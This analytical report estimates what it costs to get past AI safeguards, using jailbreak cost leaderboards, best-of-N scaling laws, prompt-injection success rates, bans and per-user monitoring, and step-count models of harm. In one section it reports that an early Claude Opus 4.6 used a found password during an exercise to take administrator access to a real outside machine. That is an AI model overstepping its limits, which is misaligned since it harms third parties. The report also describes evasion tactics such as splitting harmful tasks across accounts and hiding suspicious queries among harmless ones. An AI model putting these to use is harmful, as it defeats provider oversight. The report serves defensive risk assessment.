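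Suppose an attempt costs $0.05, 5% of candidates pass the screen, one candidate in 100 passes both tests, and the correction for near-duplicates is 2. These numbers are invented. Then n = 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75, and the cost is

$0.05 × 12.75 × 100 × 2 = $127.50

An attacker who skipped the screen and ran all 103 attempts on every candidate would pay $1,030. Timm and colleagues' own estimates show a similar increase, with the unscreened search costing roughly five to eleven times as much in the domains where they found jailbreaks.

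The table gives the estimated cost of the first universal jailbreak, with screening, as of July 2026.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | more than $14,200 | more than $14,200 |

The first jailbreak costs more than the average of many because of how its cost is calculated. In a plain random search the two figures would be almost the same, but the formula for the first jailbreak counts candidates that barely reach 75% only in part, and it gives a higher cost when the successful candidates resemble each other.

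FAR.AI's own publicity page, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes Grok 4.5's cyber domain as reachable for $24, but that is the average spend. The estimated cost of the first jailbreak there is $206. The page also says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. The technical report doesn't support this, because a jailbreak counted as universal if it passed the bar in a single domain, and none passed in biology.

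The correction for near-duplicates is the most debatable part of the formula. Timm and colleagues treat two candidates as similar if they share many building blocks, and reason that ten variations on one idea leave a model less exposed than ten separate ideas. Similarity is a good reason to think one patch could fix all ten, but it doesn't make the first one harder to find. If 10 of 1,000 candidates work, an attacker who draws from them at random will need about the same number of tries to find one whether or not the ten are alike.

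The estimates also changed when the researchers varied how the attacker screens candidates. The median cost across the five domains ranged from $120 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A stricter universality requirement even lowers the estimate, because it takes fewer attempts to confirm. Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

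### The $14,200 lower bound

No candidate was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the formula would give an infinite price for both models. Timm and colleagues instead used the rule of three to calculate a lower bound. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, the share that would work is probably below 3 in 1,000. On that basis, they are 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak by this method, if one exists, would cost at least about $14,200.

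The bound reflects the size of the search more than the strength of a particular model. It is the same for all five domains on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although those four products have very different safeguards. The true cost could be $15,000 or $15 million. The bound is best read as applying to the average cost, since a lucky attacker could succeed on the first candidate.

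Newer models aren't always harder to break. When the red-teamer chose the combinations, ten were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. The prices also go out of date quickly. FAR.AI plans to add models as companies release them, but the published figures date from July 2026, before Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

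### What the dollar figures leave out

The price covers only the attacker's calls to the target model. Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker already has their toolkit, which includes a library of techniques, software for combining them and automated graders. Building these would cost far more than $102. An attacker without graders would also have to judge the answers personally, which a novice in chemistry can't do reliably. FAR.AI says its dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find and are not market prices.

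These figures are probably too high for an experienced attacker. A much larger share of the red-teamer's combinations than of the random ones were universal, so someone with similar judgement would need to try one or two candidates on average on Grok 4.5, instead of about 16, and about two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, instead of about 56. The calls to the model would then cost very little, and most of the effort would be the years spent acquiring that judgement.

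The graders checked whether answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were correct. If a jailbreak makes the model less accurate, the attacker may pay $102 for instructions that fail. AISI's timings are more informative here because the institute requires answers nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's.

The most serious omission is attacks that adapt to the target's answers, such as AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Timm and colleagues left them out because running such a search for many candidates and requests would have been too expensive.

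GPT-5.5 also withstood all 1,500 candidates, so FAR.AI's method would put the cost of bypassing it in the same range as the lower bound for GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI had developed a universal cyber jailbreak for it in six hours. The New York Times reports that AISI staff below senior leadership earn up to about $195,000 a year. Assuming 1,800 working hours a year, six hours of one person's time costs at most about $650.

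The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI updated its safeguards between the two tests, and the $650 figure excludes model access, the institute's private tools and staff training. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that a lower bound from random search is weak evidence of what a skilled attacker would pay. It is better evidence about the probably larger group of attackers who can only recombine published techniques.

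### Counting computation

Some researchers measure the effort of an attack in computation, as cryptographers do when they count the operations needed to break a cipher. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual attack success rate hides this effort, because it measures only the share of harmful requests on which an attack works within a fixed number of attempts. If an attack works on one model at the first attempt and on another at the tenth, a test that allows ten attempts scores both at 100%.

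The researchers count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Running a model takes about 2 × N × L operations, where N is its number of parameters and L is the length of the text in tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 trillion operations to process 250 tokens. They add up the operations an attack uses, including those of any second model that helps to write the prompts, and plot the total against the share of harmful requests broken so far. They use the plot to find how much computation it takes to break half of the requests.

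The method distinguishes between attacks with similar success rates. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three attacks on open-weight models. The first applies ready-made disguises to a request, the second has another model rewrite the prompt after each refusal, and the third uses the target's internal calculations to search for a string of text that makes it comply. They measured the computation each attack needed to succeed on half of the requests. From the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to the 7-billion-parameter version, it rose 20-fold for the third attack. It rose less than threefold for the ready-made disguises, which took little computation to begin with and still worked on 94% of requests against the larger model within ten steps.

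Extra safety training had mixed effects. Within ten steps, the attack that uses the model's internals worked on 36% of requests to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 67% of requests to a version with additional safety training. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because the training used prompts in natural language, while the attack produces strings that look nothing like them. Within the safety-trained model, the computation needed also varied about fivefold between types of harm, with harassment requiring the most and cybercrime the least. AISI also found that protection was uneven, with much larger gaps.

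The amount of computation is a weaker guide to what an attacker pays. Running one attack on 200 requests took at most about 10 hours on one graphics processor, or three minutes per request, so the price of electricity and hardware would hardly deter anyone at this scale. Someone attacking a hosted model pays the provider's prices and doesn't see how many operations each answer uses. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, and none had the classifiers or account monitoring of a commercial product. Like FAR.AI, Ehghaghi and colleagues left out attacks designed to get past a particular defence.

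Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, count something a provider can see, which is the number of times the attacker calls the target model. Every call gives the provider another chance to notice the attack, so they reduce the credit for successes that need many calls. A successful attack on one request scores

1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²

Here K is the number of calls after the first, and N is the maximum number of these extra calls allowed. A success scores 1 on the first call, 0.95 if it uses half of the extra calls, and 0.8 if it uses all of them. A failure scores 0. The discounted success rate is the average score over all requests.

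Menon and Cheng tested this on three small open-weight models. An attack that makes a single call kept its score, for example 60.8% on a model called Zephyr. An attack that rewrites its prompt over 20 rounds lost exactly a fifth of its score on all three models, falling from 60% to 48% on Zephyr. The researchers always ran this attack for all 20 rounds, so every success received the maximum discount, and the result doesn't show how early a real attacker could have stopped.

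The penalty of 0.2 was also chosen in advance. An attack that needs hundreds of calls still keeps 80% of its credit, even if a provider would have closed the account long before. A provider could set the penalty from its own records of how often it catches attackers after a given number of calls, but Menon and Cheng didn't test any detection system.

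## How repeated attempts add up, and what limits them

A single attempt on a well-defended product usually fails, so the cost of a project depends heavily on whether it helps to try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n fail. At p = 1%, 100 attempts succeed at least once 63% of the time, and 300 attempts succeed at least once 95% of the time. An attack that looks almost useless in a one-attempt test can therefore be fairly reliable for someone with a script and some patience.

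### Why the average success rate misleads

The formula assumes that every request is equally hard, which is rarely true. Suppose a test finds that 1% of all attempts succeed. One explanation is that every request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, in which case 100 attempts at each would succeed on about 63% of requests. Another is that 1% of requests always succeed and the other 99% never do. In that case, 100 attempts at each request, or even a million, would succeed on only 1% of requests.

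Most real cases lie between these extremes. If half the requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never succeed (invented numbers again), the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts at each request succeed at least once for about 43% of requests. When success rates differ between requests, the result is always lower than the formula gives for the average, so a calculation from the average alone is an upper limit. The gap can be very large, and a published success rate for single attempts doesn't show its size.

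### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Trying every request thousands of times is expensive, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use a small test to estimate how much requests differ in their probability of success. They assume that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1 depending on two numbers, α and β. For any one request, the number of successes in n attempts then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n coin tosses. This combination is called the beta-binomial model.

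The researchers try each request n times, count the successes, and find the α and β that make those counts most likely. Under this model, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), which gives

success after N attempts = 1 − (1 − success after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

If an attack breaks 60% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.4 (both hypothetical figures), it should break 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or about 84%, within 1,000 attempts. A larger α means faster growth. Feng and colleagues state the reverse at one point, but their formula shows that growth is faster when α is larger.

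They tested the beta-binomial model on 159 harmful requests from a public benchmark, using three automated attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and the open-weight Llama-3.1-8B) and two automated graders. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the share of requests broken within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that takes each request's observed success rate at face value. If all 100 attempts at a request fail, the simpler method predicts that 1,000 would fail too, though the true success rate could easily be 1%. For example, an attack that randomly changes the letters of a prompt broke 92.6% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini within 1,000 attempts, according to one grader. The simpler method predicted 77.2%, and the beta-binomial model predicted 89.4%.

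The same attack also did worse than a specially trained attack model on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A test that allows only one attempt can therefore rank attacks in the wrong order, and a developer who relies on it may fix the less dangerous one first.

The method's main weakness is its use of a beta distribution, which implies that every request would eventually succeed if repeated enough times. This probably mattered little here, because both models were easy to break. On a product whose classifiers block some requests every time, the method could predict successes that would never happen.

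### When success grows slowly and when it grows quickly

The hardest requests determine the success rate after many attempts, because the easy ones have already succeeded. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026), published by Harvard's Kempner Institute, uses this to explain two patterns of growth in the success rate. If the model refuses some requests almost every time, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded shrinks slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. This is polynomial growth, and it has the same form as the formula above. If even the hardest request has some minimum chance of success on each attempt, every further attempt removes at least that fraction of the remaining requests, so their share shrinks exponentially.

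Repeated attempts succeed much faster when every request has some minimum chance of success. Without an attack, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, gave safe answers to many harmful requests nearly every time. When the researchers added an optimised string of text to each request, even the requests it handled most safely got a safe answer only about 90% of the time. If every request has at least a 10% chance of success per attempt, 50 attempts would leave at most about 0.5% of requests without an unsafe answer. Under slow growth, with an exponent of 0.4 chosen for illustration, ten times as many attempts would cut the share of requests without an unsafe answer by only 60%.

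Halder and colleagues found broadly the same patterns in open-weight models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, using two benchmarks and two automated attacks. They call the added text prompt injection, although here the attacker is the user. A stronger OpenAI model stayed on the slow path under attack, which suggests that the pattern depends on the attack's strength relative to the model's safety training.

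In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both patterns. The fast phase may come from the test set, because any finite list of requests has a hardest one. Once attacks have succeeded on the others, the curve follows that last request and falls exponentially, even if much harder requests exist outside the list. Biroli also finds that the exponent in the slow phase rises gradually with the number of attempts, so a formula with a fixed exponent will predict too few successes in the long run. Feng and colleagues' results fit this, as nine of their twelve predictions were too low and two were too high.

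Biroli's model, fitted to at most 100 variations of each prompt, predicted results for 10,000. But the evidence comes from only five open-weight models with at most 9 billion parameters. Most of it comes from adding random noise to a model's internal representation of the prompt, which a customer of a hosted product can't do. The evidence also excludes attacks that adapt to the model's answers.

Adaptive attacks on the best-defended products seem to reach their limit early. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in June 2026 with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Almost all the confirmed successes came from attacks in which a second model rewrites the prompt after each refusal. These attacks usually succeeded within the first one or two rewrites, and further rewriting added little. That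 is closer to the case where a few requests succeed easily and the rest keep failing than to the case where each request succeeds 1% of the time.

### Asking the same question ten times

The simplest way to repeat an attempt is to ask again without any jailbreak. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues sent each of the 360 harmful requests from their leaderboard to each model ten times. They counted a request as answered if at least one reply passed all the graders. Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15.

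All 17 answered requests were technical, and no model answered any of the 180 requests that openly stated a harmful aim. Seven of the 15 that Grok answered were among the 36 technical requests about radiological and nuclear weapons. If all 360 requests were equally hard for Grok, each attempt would have about a 0.4% chance of success, and 100 attempts at each request would get answers to about 35% of them. The true figure is probably much lower, because the successes were clustered in a few weak areas.

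The researchers also recorded how often the provider blocked a request before the model started to answer. Fable 5's block rate was 100% in every domain, so repeating a request would not have helped. Grok blocked about 80% of the biology requests but only 2.8% of the technical radiological and nuclear ones, where it did worst. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked most biology and cyber requests but few others, so its good result in the remaining domains depended mainly on later safeguards. Blocking can vary between attempts, so a persistent user has some chance of getting through when a request's classifier score is close to the threshold. These block rates apply only to plainly worded requests.

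### Prompt injection by number of attempts

Some developers' system cards, the documents that report a model's test results at release, give success rates for prompt injection by number of attempts. In Claude Opus 4.5's results from November 2025, attackers in a test by Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

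This report's newest figures for attackers' success rate by number of attempts are from July 2026, for Claude Opus 5. They stop at 15 attempts, when attackers had succeeded 2.0% of the time, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). On the same test, the 15-attempt rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

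The table compares the measured rates with those the formula for independent attempts predicts from the first measured rate. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat.

| Model and test | One attempt | Many attempts, measured | Many attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |
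| Claude Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The formula overestimates the success rate every time, so some tasks must be much harder to attack than others. For Opus 4.5, the share of tasks left unbroken fell from 66.4% after 10 attempts to 37% after 100. If it fell by the same proportion again, 1,000 attempts would succeed about 79% of the time. The rows are not directly comparable because, the Japanese technology site TechFeed reports, Anthropic and its partners replaced the older Gray Swan benchmark after Claude models had almost stopped failing it.

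The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the same type of attack had a 78.6% success rate after 200 attempts, which added safeguards reduced to 57.1%. In a similar setting, no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

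OpenAI's figures for hidden-instruction attacks on GPT-5.6 are averages per attack, such as 3.77% for Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. They don't show whether a second or hundredth attempt helps the attacker.

In plain misuse, every attempt goes through an account, so the provider has several ways to limit attempts. In prompt injection, bans don't reach the attacker, and the number of attempts depends on how often someone's AI tool reads material the attacker controls. An attacker can get more attempts by placing the same instructions on many pages or sending them to many people.

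### Rate caps and bans

A rate cap limits how many requests an account can make in a given period. On its own, it mostly delays an attacker. With a cap of 20 attempts a day and a 1% chance of success per attempt (both figures invented), an attacker has a 55% chance of succeeding by the end of the fourth day, and one with ten accounts would reach that chance on the first day. A cap helps more when the provider uses the delay to examine the account.

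A ban ends the account's attempts altogether. Suppose each failed attempt brings a ban with probability d. On any attempt, the attacker succeeds with probability p, fails and loses the account with probability (1 − p)d, or fails and can try again. Repeating this until one of the first two happens, an account succeeds before its ban with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

At p = 1% and d = 5%, this is 0.01 / 0.0595, or about 17%. The attacker therefore needs about six accounts per success, each lasting about 17 attempts on average. Bans don't change the expected total of 100 attempts, but they force the attacker to keep replacing accounts, so the deterrent depends on what a replacement costs.

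The number of accounts per success is 1 + (1 − p)d/p, or roughly 1 + d/p when p is small. It therefore depends mainly on how d compares with p:

| Success per attempt (p) | d = 1% | d = 5% | d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11 accounts | 51 accounts | 201 accounts |
| 1% | 2 | 6 | 21 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

Bans and classifiers strengthen each other. If a provider cuts the chance that an attempt succeeds (p) from 1% to 0.1% and raises the chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban (d) from 5% to 20%, the attacker needs about 200 accounts on average instead of 6. Bans do little against an attacker who already has a reliable jailbreak, because that attacker rarely fails.

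The formula leaves out two factors that have opposite effects. The provider may discover a successful attempt later and ban the account, which makes a second success harder. But an attacker can do much of the searching elsewhere, for instance on an open-weight model, and try only promising jailbreaks on the monitored product. Raising d is also hard, because most blocked requests come from innocent people. A provider can be more confident that a user is malicious after several suspicious requests from the same account, but only if it looks at those requests together.

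### Split tasks and monitoring by user

An attacker can avoid blocked requests by splitting a harmful task into questions that look harmless. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how well this works and whether a provider can detect it. They assumed the attacker has a weak model without safeguards and access to a strong model with safeguards. The weak model splits the task, the strong one answers the parts, and the weak one combines the answers.

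To measure uplift, the researchers needed questions that a weak model gets wrong and a safe model refuses. They used GPT-4.1 to rewrite questions from an existing test of hazardous knowledge into more dangerous ones. They kept a question only if several strong, permissive models agreed on the answer, Claude refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the candidates met these criteria, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions in biology and a smaller set in cybersecurity.

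When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly. The best of four jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%, and the paper's own splitting method raised it to 50.6%, with a limit of 12 calls to the strong model per question. The weak model alone did about as well as guessing. Splitting helped less in cybersecurity and on models that refused less, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, where ordinary jailbreaks did better. All the models were from 2025. Choosing the right option on a test is much easier than carrying out a project, so the results are better evidence that splitting gets past refusals than that it enables real harm.

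Checks on single requests mostly missed the split questions. Brown and colleagues measured detection by the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard, an open-weight classifier, reached 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on split questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76. The test was harder than sorting ordinary traffic because the harmless questions came from the same hazardous fields.

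Monitoring each user's requests as a group can reveal a harmful task split across them. The simplest version examines only the latest requests, but an attacker can defeat it by sending enough harmless ones to push the suspicious ones out of view. Brown and colleagues instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old, and had a model judge them together. Detection rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger of two judge models, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller, specially trained one, so the benefit depends on the judge's ability to connect the requests.

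False alarms remained a serious problem. When the researchers set the monitor to catch 90% of harmful users, only 13% to 19% of the users it flagged were harmful, depending on how many harmless requests the attackers mixed in. For checks on single requests, only 0.3% of flags were correct when one request in 1,000 was harmful. This comparison probably favors monitoring by user, because harmful users seem to have been much more common in the test than harmful requests. On a real service, where very few users are attackers, an even larger share of flags would be wrong, so a person should review the account before any ban.

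The approach depends on the provider knowing which requests come from the same person. If an attacker spread 60 suspicious questions over 20 accounts, for example, each account would show only three, which might look no worse than a student's curiosity. Brown and colleagues discuss this weakness but did not measure it. They argue that new accounts take effort and need separate payment or identity details, and that switching between them can create patterns a provider can spot. Stolen API keys weaken that argument, because a legitimate customer's normal traffic then hides the attacker's requests without extra effort.

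## How many successes different harms require

Some harms fit the common saying among security professionals that a defender has to succeed every time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Others require dozens of correct answers in sequence, so one successful attempt gets the attacker almost nowhere. The same safeguard can therefore be nearly useless against one harm and very effective against another.

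### Harms that one success completes

Stealing one credential, such as a password or an API key, can be enough for an attacker, because it gives access to everything its owner can reach. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real organisation's computer during a hacking exercise, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. The exercise should have had no internet access, and the model thought the outside machine was part of the test. It found a password in a file and used it to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and viewed one person's personal information. A criminal who got the same password from a company's AI tool by prompt injection could have done the same.

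Hijacking a payment takes even less. If an AI agent can transfer money, one hidden instruction that changes the recipient is enough to steal it. The attacker can also target many victims at once. In a hypothetical case where 1,000 agents read the same poisoned page and each had a 0.2% chance of obeying it, the July 2026 first-attempt rate for Claude Opus 5, the attacker would have about an 86% chance of at least one success.

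Some harms take many steps but require only one complete success, because the attacker can cheaply rerun the whole process. Writing an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, is often like this. In a test that Anthropic published in autumn 2026, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, built complete exploits for Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 runs. Anthropic's own Claude Mythos did so in 56 of 410, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. At GLM-5.3's success rate of 12%, an attacker would need about eight runs on average. The seven failures would do the attacker little harm, since each exploit can be tested in private. Some flaws are probably much easier to exploit than others, so the number of runs needed would vary widely.

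Even for these harms, saying that an attacker needs to succeed "only once" is misleading if the failures attract attention. Fouad Matin of OpenAI made this point in December 2025 about brute-force attacks, which depend on a model working for a long time. "In any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily," he said, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). That reassurance applies only to defended environments, and the Mexican campaign lasted two and a half months.

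### Fifty steps in a row

Making a chemical or biological weapon is at the other extreme. Sharma and colleagues' paper on Constitutional Classifiers sets three conditions for AI to give a novice significant uplift. The answers must be reliably accurate, because novices can't check them. The model must help with the vast majority of the questions that come up. The answers must also be more detailed and specific than general knowledge. A universal jailbreak meets all three conditions, so the researchers concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks.

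They illustrate the argument with a simple model. A project has N steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability s, so

chance that the project succeeds = s^N

They assume that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with an answer as detailed as an unprotected model's, 50% of the time with half that detail, and 5% of the time with less. Without safeguards, s is therefore 95%. For the protected model, they took the best red-teamer in Anthropic's bounty programme, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all reports. They gave the attacker a 60% chance of a full answer at each step and a 40% chance of a half-detailed one, so

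s = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

These safeguards cut the chance of success at a single step only from 95% to 77%. The chance of succeeding at 50 steps in a row falls from about 8% to about 0.0002%, or one in 470,000. Sharma and colleagues describe this as a reduction of five orders of magnitude (100,000-fold), but their inputs give about 36,000-fold.

The 60% figure favors the attacker because it comes from the best of more than 100 participants, who also received feedback on which answers had passed. The calculation also leaves out the 5% case, because the researchers assume that even the unsuccessful questions got half-detailed answers. But the result is extremely sensitive to s, the success rate per step. If s were 85% with safeguards instead of 77%, the 50-step project would be about 140 times as likely to succeed. No one has measured these rates on a real project, so the model is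 good evidence that small losses compound, but not of how much.

### Noticing and repeating a failed step

The model also assumes that the attacker gets only one try at each step. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real novices could probably recover from some errors by asking further questions. An attacker who can tell when a step has failed, and can repeat it until it works, needs an average of about 65 tries (50 ÷ 0.77) to finish the project with safeguards in place and about 53 (50 ÷ 0.95) without them. Safeguards that make success 36,000 times less likely when each step allows one try would therefore add only 23% more work for this attacker.

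Most projects probably fall between these cases, with some mistakes obvious at once and others visible only much later. The table uses the paper's success rates, but the intervals between checks are invented. It assumes an attacker who finds a failure has to redo everything since the last check.

| When the attacker can spot a failure | Expected steps without safeguards | Expected steps with safeguards | Ratio |
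|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 53 | 65 | 1.2 |
| After every 10 steps | 84 | 682 | 8.2 |
| Only after all 50 steps | 650 | 24 million | 36,000 |

The important factor is therefore the number of steps an attacker must take without being able to check the work. A faulty program usually fails visibly when someone runs it, so safeguards that make answers slightly worse do little against hacking. In a laboratory, a mistake may show up weeks later, and a novice may not know which step caused it. An expert would notice the mistake sooner and get more out of the same flawed answers.

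Repeating a step also helps less if the safeguards respond the same way every time. Suppose the attacker gets three tries at each step. If the detail of the answer varies independently between tries, the 50-step project succeeds 54% of the time. If the attacker instead gets the same half-detailed answer on every try for 40% of the steps, it succeeds about 8% of the time, the same as for an attacker who gets one try per step and faces no safeguards.

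### Counting the time that safeguards cost

If attackers can try again after failing, safeguards mainly use up their time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes a model based on this idea. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is below a stated level. The paper gives a worked example for a hypothetical developer.

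They consider novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks on a project to cause large-scale harm. Experts estimate how many such projects start each year (a), how much damage a successful one does on average (D), and how long attackers are willing to keep going. A probability density f(t) describes that willingness, where t is time. A second curve, p(t), gives the chance that a project succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it. The expected damage per year is then

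R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Clymer and colleagues use three versions of the success curve: p_none without an AI assistant, p_pre with an assistant that has no safeguards, and p_post with an assistant that has them. The risk that the deployed product adds is

uplift = R_post − R_none

R_none here uses p_none, as the paper's definitions require, although the formula in the paper has p_pre. Uplift in this model is an amount of expected damage per year, summed over all attackers, rather than the improvement in one attacker's chances.

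The developer estimates p_pre from tests of what the model can do, and then works out how far safeguards delay the attacker. If an attacker makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards. Evading the safeguards for those r requests takes an extra E(r), so

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The attacker ends up with the same chance of success as before but reaches it later. Some attackers will have given up by then.

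A red team measures E(r) by trying to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests while the developer records the time spent. The developer doesn't ban red-teamers, because that would slow the search and make the results noisier. Instead, it tells them when they would have lost an account and adds the time needed to replace it to the total. A separate team estimates that replacement time by trying to get past the identity checks.

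### An example with 100 requests

Suppose a project needs answers to 100 requests and the attacker can use 10 answers a day, so it takes 10 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards takes four hours per request, that adds 400 hours, or 50 eight-hour days, for a total of 60 days. If the attacker instead spends 40 hours finding one universal jailbreak, that adds only 5 days, for a total of 15.

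To estimate risk from these delays, suppose also that 50 such projects start each year, anyone who gets all the answers has a 10% chance of success, and the same work takes 120 days without AI. The table also includes a guess at how many attackers would persist for that long. All these numbers are invented.

| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who persist | Successes per year | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
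| No AI assistant | 120 | 2% | 0.1 | |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10 | 80% | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Four hours of evasion per request | 60 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| One universal jailbreak, 40 hours | 15 | 60% | 3.0 | 2.9 |

When attackers must get past the safeguards separately for each answer, the safeguards remove about 90% of the added risk. A universal jailbreak restores about three quarters of the risk that an unprotected assistant would add. With these figures, an attacker recovers the time spent on a universal jailbreak after 10 requests. For a harm that needs only one answer, the jailbreak would take more time than it saves, and the safeguards add half a day of work either way.

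Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false, but that a developer can set all of them cautiously. One is that the number of projects per year is fixed, so the model underestimates risk if an easy jailbreak attracts people who would not otherwise have started. Another is that AI affects risk only by changing how long a project takes, so a subtly wrong answer can only cause delay. The step model accounts for the quality of answers but not for time.

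The focus on novices is also becoming harder to justify. According to WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that its 2025 models were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It said it could no longer give that assurance for its current models. A trained biologist would need help with far fewer steps than a novice. With fewer requests, E(r) is smaller, and the attacker may not need a universal jailbreak.

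### A jailbreak that appears after release

A developer's pre-release measurement of E(r) can be wrong a month later, because many more people start looking for jailbreaks after release. Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak defeats the safeguards completely on a chosen date. They drew random starting dates for attackers' projects. Each project still unfinished when the jailbreak appears keeps the chance of success it had reached, and from then on that chance rises as fast as it would with an unprotected assistant.

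Averaged over many runs, the risk levels off after release, climbs once the jailbreak appears, and levels off again at a higher value. With the example settings, it takes three months to cross the hypothetical developer's threshold. The developer promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within one month of learning that risk is heading for the threshold, which leaves about two months to spare.

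That margin exists only because the projects are slow. In the example above, someone who started on the day the jailbreak became public would have all 100 answers in 10 working days, before a one-month response was complete. Clymer and colleagues accept that one month is too long if a jailbreak lets a user cause large-scale harm within days, and that this kind of safety case is hard to make where a few requests are enough. They leave fast harms to future work, so the model is of little use for stolen credentials and hijacked payments.

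The developer also has to learn of the jailbreak before it can respond. Clymer and colleagues propose that red-teaming continue throughout deployment, and that the developer buy jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. This would catch jailbreaks that people share or sell, but not ones that attackers keep private.

It is uncertain whether developers would respond within a month. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee any action. Gleave, who co-wrote the paper, leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these developers before release, so less well-connected researchers probably fare worse.

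### Whether jailbroken answers are worse

Both models depend on how good an AI's answers are once a jailbreak works. If jailbreaks made the AI much less capable, safeguards would protect against long projects even after an attacker got past them.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, set out to measure this loss. Answers about weapons are hard to grade, so they used questions with known answers, such as school mathematics and multiple-choice biology. They instructed or retrained models to refuse those questions. For one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded the mathematics to mention things like bombs, so that its existing refusal training would reject it. They then jailbroke the models, looked only at the questions that got an answer, and calculated

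jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

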